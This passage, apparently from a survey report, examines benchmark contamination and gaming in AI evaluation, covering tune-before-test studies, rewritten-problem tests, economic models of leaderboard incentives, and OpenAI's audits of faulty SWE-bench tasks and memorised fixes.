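| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 remained statistically significant. One explanation is that the practice did not match the test. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, while most practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. This supports their explanation but also shows a weakness of the method. Someone can always attribute a remaining gap to the wrong kind of practice, so it is hard to count the gap as proof of real improvement.

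A gap of half a point is consistent with continued progress in AI, because the equation compares models with equal compute and so leaves out what developers gained by using more. It also doesn't account for the cost of running a model. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which used similar training compute but was almost nine times as large and therefore much more expensive to run.

The age of the models is a more serious limit. Developers trained all 56 between March 2021 and June 2024, before the boom in reinforcement learning environments. Another 36 models with post-training gave similar results, though a gap of 2.7 points remained on GSM8K. Today's models have had far more practice, on tasks that take hours, so the 2024 proportions may no longer hold.

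### Do benchmarks agree after equal practice?

If uneven preparation distorts scores, preparing every model equally should make model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately on practice data for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

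They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ordered about 76 percent of model pairs the same way before the practice and 88 percent after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately at first, with a $\tau$ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

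Fine-tuning might have created this agreement artificially. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured the models' perplexity, or how well they predict ordinary text, on documents written after the models' release. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning was a good predictor of benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78. The adjusted rankings therefore reflect something that was already in the models. For models with post-training, the average $\tau$ was only 0.51, but post-training tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity is a poor guide to their ability.

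Agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that they are accurate, though. After equal practice, a single factor accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores, up from 70 percent, and models trained with more compute ranked higher on that factor. Tune-before-test may therefore mostly measure how large and well trained a model is in general. If a developer has worked for months to make a model good at medicine, giving its competitors the same medical practice could erase a difference that hospitals would care about. Zhang and colleagues accept this and describe their method as a measure of potential, to use alongside ordinary scores. It is more useful to a company that plans to train the model further than to one that will use the model as sold.

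The method also has practical limits. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, many newer benchmarks have no practice data, and some companies do not let outsiders fine-tune their models. If the method became standard, it would change how much developers gain by preparing, an effect to study with economic models.

### Training on reworded test questions

Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for matching strings of words, which misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call training on reworded questions and other equivalent items soft contamination. They count a training item as equivalent to a test question if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, includes the task of writing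 a function that flattens a nested list. The public training data for the model Olmo 3 contained a different program that did the same job.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for test questions in a 1 percent sample of Olmo 3's general training text and all of its post-training data, using a language model to judge whether the closest matches were equivalent. They found equivalents for every MBPP question and for 76 percent of those from CodeForces, a harder programming test. Standard filters, including the one Olmo's developers had used, each caught at most 6.5 percent of these equivalents. The search also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The developers have since removed those copies.

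The figure for MBPP is less serious than it sounds. Flattening a list is an ordinary exercise that any good programming course would include. A model that learned it from a textbook has learned some programming, so finding an equivalent does not show that the score is inflated.

The team trained Olmo 3 on equivalents of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which sets reasoning problems in stories, accuracy on the half it had not trained on rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent. Training on exact copies of the questions had the same effect. Contamination can therefore work as practice, improving a model's performance even on questions that have not leaked.

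It is harder to tell whether the model became better at reasoning or only at MuSR. Its accuracy on TrueDetective, a related test of detective stories, stayed at about 28 percent. But random guessing would give about 24 percent, so the test was probably too hard to detect an improvement. The programming results suggest that some of the learning carried over to new questions. Training on equivalents of MBPP questions raised accuracy by 7 points on the held-out half of MBPP and by 12 points on HumanEval, while training on exact copies did not improve HumanEval accuracy. But on ZebraLogic, training on reworded puzzles barely helped, and one heavily altered set made the model worse.

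Those experiments used only test equivalents, but real training data contain few of them. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are equivalent to a given test question. They added MuSR equivalents at that rate to ordinary post-training data for three models. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the untouched half of MuSR than the same models trained on clean data. This difference is probably near the upper end of what happens in practice, because the team found no natural equivalents of MuSR in Olmo's data and added equivalents of 125 questions at once, which made up 5 percent of the training set. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

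### Looking for contamination with damaged questions

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of contamination without access to training data. One copy of a model passes a test question on to another copy, which answers without seeing the original. In the clean version, the first copy passes on the question as fully as it can. In the noisy version, up to nine copies each delete details, reword the question and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy receives all the altered questions together.

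Song and colleagues reasoned that damaged questions should be harder, so a model that does better on them than on the originals may be recognising fragments of a test it has seen. They call this contamination sensitivity. They tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions. With eight noisy copies, 10 of the 12 models scored higher than they had on the clean questions, and with nine copies, 8 did.

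This is weak evidence of contamination. Eight damaged versions of a question may together contain more information than one faithful version, and Song and colleagues did not test several faithful versions together. When models saw only one noisy copy, and so could not combine information across copies, only five of the 12 beat their clean score. Some results also look like technical failures. The largest gain, 26 points, came from a model that scored only 16 percent on the clean version and zero in three of the nine noisy conditions.

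### Writing new questions of the same kind

A more direct method is to write a new test that matches the old one and compare the scores. The best-known early example is GSM1k, a set of new grade-school math problems that people wrote to match GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) used it to check whether models' GSM8K scores held up on problems they could not have seen. If the new test is equally hard, a lower score on it suggests familiarity with the old questions. Matching the difficulty takes care, and writing and checking new competition-level math problems by hand is expensive.

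*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing of new versions of existing problems. A language model turns each problem into a template, along with one program that picks new values and another that calculates the answer. For example, "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a problem about $n$ apples and $k$ given away, with the answer $n - k$. The programs can then produce as many new versions as needed. Experts checked all 220 competition-level questions in the main comparison and accepted every one.

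The team tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the original and new versions of problems from two years of the AIME school competition and two other mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original problems (%) | New versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5 | 70.3 |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both AIME tests. New numbers can make a problem harder, so Beyond-AIME and GSM8K serve as controls. Scores hardly changed on Beyond-AIME, which is at least as difficult as AIME but much less widely used. Scores fell twice as far on the 2024 AIME problems as on the 2025 ones, which had been public for less time. Cheng and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models were familiar with particular AIME problems. In some cases a model solved the original problem but reused a step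 in the new version that no longer applied. GSM8K is even better known than AIME, but these models could solve grade-school problems whether or not they had seen them, so familiarity added nothing to their GSM8K scores.

The loss also varied between models, which affects rankings. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points on AIME 2024, twice the average, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth.

Similar drops appear in longer programming tasks. The MaxxBench benchmark makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8 percent of the original tasks and 68.0 percent of the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. The comparison had no control like Beyond-AIME, so some of the drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks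 harder.

Testing a model on new versions of old problems can show whether it has memorised answers and solutions, but not whether it has practised that type of task. Tune-before-test can reveal such practice, but only in models that outsiders can fine-tune. For a closed model, the best available check is to test the same skill in a different format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did when they removed the lettered options from MMLU.

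## What do economic models predict when effort follows a score?

Economists predict that paying for a score draws effort away from work the score leaves out, unless the two kinds of work support each other. In recent theories of AI leaderboards, developers may never settle on an amount of test preparation if a little of it is enough to win a better rank. The theories differ on whether bigger prizes for the winner help, mainly because effort can build skill in some of them and only raises the score in others.

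### Paying for one task out of two

The standard theory comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. Both effects can occur at once, and the theory shows what determines which is larger.

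A worker divides effort between a measured task, $t_1$, and an unmeasured task, $t_2$. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a reward $\alpha$ for each unit of measured output. The worker bears a cost $C(t_1, t_2)$ and chooses the efforts that maximize pay minus cost. Total value is the benefit to the employer minus the cost to the worker. Pay does not appear in the total because it only moves money from the employer to the worker.

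Suppose that a team at an AI company works on fixing software bugs, which a benchmark measures, and on making the model's code easy to maintain, which no benchmark measures. Let the team's cost be

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2 - 6(t_1 + t_2).$$

The squared terms make each task harder the more of it the team already does. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2$ means that work on one task makes the other more costly, because both need the same people. The last term is the satisfaction the team gets from its work, which is why it does some unrewarded work at all. The team adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more equals the reward for it:

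$$t_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2 - 6 = \alpha, \qquad t_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1 - 6 = 0.$$

Solving these gives $t_1 = 4 + \tfrac{4}{3}\alpha$ and $t_2 = 4 - \tfrac{2}{3}\alpha$. Each unit of bug fixing is worth 4 to the company. The table shows the total value when a unit of maintainability is worth 10 and when it is worth 2, with costs measured relative to their level at zero reward.

| Reward $\alpha$ | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Added cost | Total value if unmeasured work is worth 10 | Total value if it is worth 2 |
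|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 56 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 46 | 30 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

When maintainability is worth 10, even a small reward does harm. When it is worth 2, a reward of 3 is an improvement, but a reward of 6 is too large. Measured output triples in both cases, so a manager who watched only the benchmark would call the strongest reward a success.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward for the general case:

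$$\alpha^* = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

- $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks.
- $C_{12}$ is how much work on one task raises the cost of adding work on the other.
- $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how fast the cost of adding work rises within each task.
- $\sigma^2$ is the random variation in the score, and $r$ is how much the worker dislikes risk.

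In the example, $C_{12}$ is ½ and both $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are 1. If the score has no random variation, the best reward is $4 - 10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -1$ in the first case and $4 - 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 3$ in the second. A negative reward means the company would gain by slightly discouraging work on the benchmark. The best reward is weaker when the score is noisier, because the worker's pay then depends more on luck.

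The result changes if the two tasks help each other, so that $C_{12}$ is negative. To model this, we can replace $+\tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2$ with $-\tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2$ in the cost and lower the 6 to 2 so that the team still starts at four units of each task. A reward of 6 then raises measured effort to 12 and unmeasured effort to 8. Even with maintainability worth 10, total value rises from 56 to 104. A strong benchmark incentive is therefore much safer if learning to fix bugs also makes it easier to write clean code.

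Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best bonus for a measured task is zero, however accurate the measurement. A home builder can spend time on finishing punctually, which the customer can measure, or on working carefully, which the customer can't. If each hour spent on one task replaces an hour on the other, and the job is worthless without care, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to stop taking care. The customer does better to pay a fixed wage if the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus.

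Another of their remedies is to give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. An AI company can divide its staff this way, but both teams would still be changing the same model.

### A game between developers

An employer can lower a bonus that is doing harm. The people who run a leaderboard can't, because customers, investors and journals decide what a high rank is worth. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, ask what happens when developers compete for such rewards and the evaluator controls only the test. Their game has these parts:

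- $\theta_i$ is the capability of developer $i$'s model, as a single number. They number the models from strongest to weakest.
- $e_i$ is the effort that developer $i$ spends on preparing for the benchmark.
- $v(\theta, e)$ is the score of a model with capability $\theta$ after effort $e$.
- $R_j$ is the reward for finishing in place $j$. A better place never pays less.
- $c(e)$ is the cost of effort, and each further unit costs at least as much as the one before.

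Each developer wants to maximise

$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i).$$

Chen and colleagues assume that developers know each other's capabilities and choose their efforts at the same time, while the evaluator sees only scores. A more capable model scores higher with equal effort, and effort has diminishing returns. They also assume that the extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

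They then look for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a set of definite effort levels at which no developer could gain by changing its own. Any such equilibrium must rank the models correctly, apart from ties. Suppose that a weaker model scored above a stronger one. Its developer could save effort by dropping back to the stronger model's score but prefers not to, so the better rank must be worth at least the effort saved. The stronger model's developer could move up with no more than that amount of effort and would gain at least as much. It would therefore overtake, so the starting point was not an equilibrium.

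If the ranking is correct, the developer in last place gains nothing from its effort and cuts it to zero. The next developer up can then stay ahead without any effort, so it also stops. As long as ties go to the stronger model, the same reasoning applies all the way to the top, so the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody prepares for the test.

It remains to check whether somebody would break that truce. Let $e_r^{\text{req}}$ be the smallest effort that lifts the model in place $r$ just above the model in place $r-1$. Its developer gains by overtaking if

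$$c(e_r^{\text{req}}) < R_{r-1} - R_r,$$

that is, if overtaking costs less than the extra reward. When this is true of even one pair of neighbours, the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. When it is true of none, zero preparation is an equilibrium. Jumping several places at once would not pay either, because under these assumptions it costs at least as much as all the single steps together.

Large gaps between rewards therefore cause the instability. Chen and colleagues write at one point that the arms race arises when rewards are "sufficiently flat", but their theorem and its proof imply the opposite. They also say in the abstract that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but under their theorem this depends on the size of the rewards, which they do not measure for any real leaderboard.

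A small example shows how the competition keeps cycling. Without preparation, developer A's model would score 70 and developer B's would score 67. Each extra point costs either developer 1 unit of money, first place pays 10 and second place pays 4. B spends just over 3 to pass A and win 6 more in prize money. A spends a little to retake the lead, and the two continue until A has spent 3 and its model scores 73. B would now have to spend more than 6 to win the extra 6, so it stops spending. A then no longer needs to prepare, so it stops too, and the cycle starts again.

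Overtaking another model takes the least effort when scores are close together, as they are on saturated tests and on very hard new ones, where every model does badly.

### How common practice changes the game

Tune-before-test lets the evaluator increase the effort a developer needs to overtake a competitor. If every model receives the same amount of practice $\Delta$, model $i$'s score becomes $v(\theta_i, \Delta + e_i)$, where $e_i$ is its developer's own preparation. Because effort has diminishing returns, that preparation adds less to the score when $\Delta$ is larger. Chen and colleagues prove that the effort required to overtake, $e_r^{\text{req}}$, never falls as $\Delta$ rises. Once $\Delta$ is large enough that no developer gains by overtaking, zero extra preparation is an equilibrium, and it remains one at any higher $\Delta$.

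They illustrated this with Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They used a model's size as a stand-in for its capability, trained each model on practice questions, and fitted a curve to its scores. If no model had practice beforehand, 18 training steps of eight examples each would be enough for one change of place in the ranking. If every model had first trained for 3,000 steps, it would take 384,668 further steps, or about three million examples.

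Chen and colleagues extrapolated the larger number from the fitted curves and did not carry out that training. The number also depends on the models coming from one family and having had similar preparation beforehand. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. They also calculate that about four common steps would deter a developer who valued overtaking at 1,000 steps of effort, but the formula holds only up to a constant factor.

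### Where the game differs from real leaderboards

The game's most consequential assumption is that effort changes only the score, so nothing would be lost if no one prepared. In practice, some preparation builds skill. For example, training on equivalents of MBPP questions also raised scores on HumanEval. An evaluator who removed the incentive to prepare for a coding test could therefore also remove a reason to improve at coding.

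Treating capability as one number is easier to defend for a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that capability, $\theta$, can be a sum of several abilities, weighted to suit the test. But a customer may need different weights, so a ranking that is correct for the benchmark can be wrong for that customer. Tune-before-test could therefore produce a stable ranking that is not useful to every customer.

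The game also leaves out mixed strategies, in which developers choose their effort at random to stay unpredictable. The example with models A and B has an equilibrium of this kind. Each developer makes no effort half the time. Otherwise, A's developer picks an amount between 0 and 3, and B's picks an amount between 3 and 6. Neither can gain by changing its plan, and the weaker model finishes first 37.5 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that the main danger is endless competition rather than a stable but wrong ranking. But if developers can randomise, the competition can settle into a pattern that regularly produces wrong rankings.

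Real scores also contain luck, which the game leaves out by using expected scores. A developer slightly behind the leader might therefore pass it by luck, without any preparation. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calculates that halving the expected overstatement of a winner's score takes about four times as many test tasks.

Tune-before-test is impossible for models that outsiders cannot fine-tune. It also costs the evaluator money, so Chen and colleagues look for the smallest $\Delta$ that works.

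### Who games a contest, and do bigger prizes help?

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, drop the assumption that all effort is preparation. Their contestants choose between creative effort $a$, such as designing a new method, and mechanistic effort $b$, such as automatically trying thousands of settings. Expected performance is

$$\mu = \nu(a, \theta) + \xi(b; \gamma),$$

where $\theta$ is the contestant's ability and $\gamma$ is the power of the available AI tools. Creative effort is more productive for abler contestants. Mechanistic effort is equally productive for everyone, and better AI tools make it more so. The organiser wants creative effort but can see only performance.

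The paper's first version, *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, compares each contestant with the same person working without prizes, for reputation alone. It calls a contestant's behavior benchmark hacking if the contest increases their mechanistic effort but not their creative effort. Qiu and colleagues prove that contestants below a certain level of ability do this and those above it do not. Weak contestants gain so little from creative work that they pursue the prize only through mechanistic effort.

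The definition excludes many strong contestants who do more mechanistic work in a contest, because their creative effort rises too. If prizes are steep enough, even the most able contestants, who would otherwise use only creative effort, start to do mechanistic work.

Qiu and colleagues also find that steeper prizes reduce the number of contestants who hack but increase how much each of them hacks. Prizes are steeper if each step up in rank increases the prize by at least as much as before. For example, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are steeper than 6, 5, 4 and 3. The larger steps lead some contestants to try creative work when they otherwise would not. Those who remain below the threshold also aim for higher scores, but they can reach them only through mechanistic effort, so they hack more.

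This looks like the reverse of Chen and colleagues' result, in which large reward gaps cause the problem. The results differ because a larger prize in the leaderboard game can encourage only preparation, whereas in the contest it also encourages new ideas. Whether a sponsor should offer one large prize therefore depends on whether new ideas can still raise the test score. Qiu and colleagues predict that they can do so less as $\gamma$ rises. Beyond a certain point, all contestants rely on mechanistic effort and the scores no longer separate strong contestants from weak ones.

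The researchers looked for evidence in 28 prediction contests held between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. A language model read almost 1,400 submitted programs and counted the creative and mechanistic techniques in each. Within the same contest, expert coders used about 0.4 more creative techniques than other contestants, where the average was just under one. The two groups did not differ significantly in their use of mechanistic techniques.

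This supports the idea that ability is correlated with creative effort, but it is weak evidence about hacking. The definition of hacking requires a comparison with people working without a contest, which the data don't include, and the analysis does not compare prize structures. Only about 3 percent of entries came with public code. The labels are also uncertain, since a stronger language model gave the same label to only 63 percent of the techniques that the first model had marked as creative.

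### How many tasks does it take to reach the top?

Many benchmarks combine the results of dozens of smaller tests, and the method of combining them affects how easily a developer can reach first place. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat each test as a voter who ranks the models, and training on a test's own data as bribing that voter. They ask how many voters a developer would have to bribe to win.

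When a benchmark's score is a simple average of its tests, the developer's best plan is to train on the tests where the model has the most to gain. Suppose a benchmark has ten tests and a model averages 70 against the leader's 76. The developer needs 60 more points in total to catch up. If the model could gain 40 points on its worst test and 25 on its next worst, training on those two would be enough.

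Mean win rate is harder to manipulate. It is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each test, averaged across tests. If a score of 90 already beats every other model, raising it to 100 adds nothing, so one very high score cannot make up for many mediocre ones.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated the minimum for every model on two real leaderboards. One covered 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and the other covered 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The table gives the median number of tests a developer would have to train on.

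| Way of combining results | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Beating each rival on at least half the tests | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The medians describe a typical model, but models near the top have the most to gain from cheating. Under the average score, three of the 22 models (14 percent) could lead by training on at most five MMLU subjects. Under mean win rate, only one model (5 percent) could, and it must be the existing leader, which needs no training.

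Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection, since they found exact answers for both leaderboards with standard software.

These estimates assume that a cheat gets a perfect score on every chosen test, loses nothing on the others and faces rivals who do not respond, so real cheating would usually require more tests. But the estimates may overstate how hard it is to gain an advantage through preparation that the rules allow. All 57 MMLU subjects use the same multiple-choice format, so practice with that format can raise scores on all of them at once.

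With mean win rate, however, adding or removing a weak model can change the order of the others. HELM, a project that runs many language-model benchmarks, used mean win rate at first but chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly for this reason. An evaluator has to weigh this instability against the extra protection from cheating.

### Does competition make developers alike?

If all developers chase the same scores, their models might become interchangeable. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies this with a game in which each developer divides its investment among several skills, such as mathematics and coding. A developer's reward is its average chance of beating a rival, with each skill weighted by its importance, minus the cost of the investment.

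When customers compare models one pair at a time, the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium if investment has strong enough diminishing returns. A tiny improvement raises the chance of winning only slightly in this game. The leaderboard game differs because a tiny improvement that moves a model past its neighbour brings the whole reward at once. Competition for rank may therefore be less stable than competition for customers who make pairwise comparisons.

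Developers can end up with identical models if they are as good as each other at turning money into each skill, but those with different strengths may specialise. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, each of two developers is four times as productive in one skill as in the other, and each invests only in its stronger skill.

Developers with different strengths can still build similar models if they share a test. In another example, two developers produce two skills in very different ways, and the evaluation gives 65 percent of the weight to the second skill. Both end up with models that are strong in the second skill and weak in the first, in almost exactly the same proportions.

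Raman and colleagues compared these predictions with ratings from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) between March 2024 and September 2026. When a developer trailed the best rival in a category by 10 more points, its next release typically improved by 4.8 more points in that category. From July 2024, the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and its lead over the fiftieth by 66 percent.

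Yet the developers still differed. After removing each developer's overall strength and each category's average, Raman and colleagues found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category showed the same relative strength or weakness in every quarter. Cohere, for instance, was consistently better at creative writing than expected from its overall rating. These differences grew at first and later shrank.

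The data are consistent with developers working on their weak categories because the leaderboard exposes them, but Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused the pattern. Developers would also fix weaknesses that customers complained about, and they learn from each other's published methods. The gaps could also be shrinking partly because voters find it harder to tell two good answers apart.

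### Choosing tasks when developers respond

An evaluator can also decide which tasks to test and how much to reveal about them. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, start from the fact that evaluators do not know every task that matters to society. If evaluators publish a fixed list of tasks, a developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed list cannot guarantee the best result for society when it leaves out some of the tasks that matter.

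Their alternative is to draw the tasks at random and keep them secret until the test. The developer then does best by training for every task it thinks might appear, in proportion to how likely each one seems. It may even train for tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because it does not know what the evaluator knows. For example, a company that has seen its model give bad advice on drug interactions might fix the problem in case someone tests for it.

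The benefit depends on what the developer expects. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most

$$4B \cdot \text{TV}(\mu, \tilde{\pi}),$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models on any task, $\mu$ is how much each task matters to society, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the developer's belief about what the evaluator will test. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two match and 1 if they have nothing in common. If developers expect another test of mathematics and coding, which dominate the benchmarks they advertise, secrecy will mostly produce more work on mathematics and coding.

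Secrecy also wears out. A test with only one task would give very noisy scores, so the evaluator needs to use several, and the developer learns from each round what kinds of task to expect. With $k$ tasks per round, the variance of the score is roughly proportional to $1/k$. After $t$ rounds the developer has seen $kt$ tasks, and the limit on the loss rises to

$$4B \cdot \frac{kt}{kt + |F|},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of tasks that exist. This applies to a developer whose beliefs were accurate at the start.

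Suppose there are 1,200 possible tasks. The loss can never exceed $B$, so the formula guarantees nothing once the developer has seen 400 of them. With 10 tasks per round, that happens after 40 rounds. With 40 tasks per round, the typical random error is half as large, but the guarantee lasts only 10 rounds, or 10 weeks if the evaluator publishes a new ranking every week.

Writing new questions of the same kinds does not solve this, because the developer has learned the kinds as well as the questions. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator must keep using outside information to find important tasks that its test has missed, and add them. This takes more work than replacing old questions, but unlike tune-before-test, it works for models that the evaluator can run but not train.

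## What happened when SWE-bench and Chatbot Arena became targets?

SWE-bench, which tests AI models on repairing real software, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, became two of the most influential measures in AI. SWE-bench scores rose quickly, but OpenAI found that many of the tasks were faulty and that models could recite some of the solutions. Still, at least 23 points of the 57-point rise on the newest SWE-bench test came from sound tasks. On Chatbot Arena, large companies privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to release. How much Chatbot Arena scores were inflated is still disputed.

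### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from bug reports and feature requests, known as issues, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It includes only issues that programmers had already resolved, all from 12 open-source Python projects. One issue was that Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. A programmer had fixed this by changing the pattern that Django uses to check usernames.

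A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code and checks that the change has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Some of SWE-bench's original tests rejected correct fixes, and some of its issues were too vague to act on. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to each task, and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

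AI companies soon put their Verified scores in launch announcements. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how the scores then spread to sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI. It cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

The score also depends on the software that connects a model to its tools. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that models' scores improved significantly when Epoch upgraded this software, its test environments and its token limits in February 2026. Epoch also deletes the part of each project's history that comes after the issue so that a model can't look up the human fix.

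### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

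The auditors found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One task's tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for work that the issue had not requested. In one case the original programmer had solved three problems at once, and the task described only one of them.
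- The other 5.1 percent had various other faults.

These percentages apply only to the 138 hard tasks. The 59.4 percent amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4 percent of the full 500. The share for the whole benchmark is at least that high, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and it is well above the 5 to 10 percent that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6 percent, which may explain much of the slowdown.

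### How OpenAI showed that models recalled the fixes

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, which could have come only from training.

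OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified to find out what they remembered. GPT-5 had the issue, the human fix and the tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A second model judged how much new information each answer contained. When an answer looked like strong evidence of recall, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples that the company published.

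All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code of the fix when given a short extract from an issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the code that the fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash gave the new username pattern from the Django fix when given only the task's ID.

This proves that the models had seen some of the fixes, but not how much their scores were inflated. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's suspicious passes came from recall, they added 6.2 points to its score. Recall may also have helped it with sound tasks, and OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recite. Recall does not show that anyone was trying to cheat, because the fixes are part of popular public code that many companies use for training.

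On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, saying that gains "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development. That conclusion is stronger than the audit supports, because the audit didn't measure how much recall had raised scores or how much the models had improved. But the test had so many faulty tasks that it could no longer reliably separate the best models.

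### What the rise on SWE-bench Pro consisted of

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI had built it with longer tasks, and its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's check found fewer and milder cases of recall on Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and the rise began before OpenAI's recommendation. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of Pro and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents then investigated. A researcher made the final decision on each task, and five engineers per task reviewed them separately. Most faults resembled those in Verified, but some tests were too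 lenient and passed incomplete fixes.

The first two rows of the table give OpenAI's results. The other rows are calculated from them, assuming that every task outside the broken group was sound.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks with lenient tests as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Highest possible score without passing a broken task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
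| Fewest broken tasks the best model must have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Smallest possible rise from sound tasks | 29.6 points | 22.9 points |

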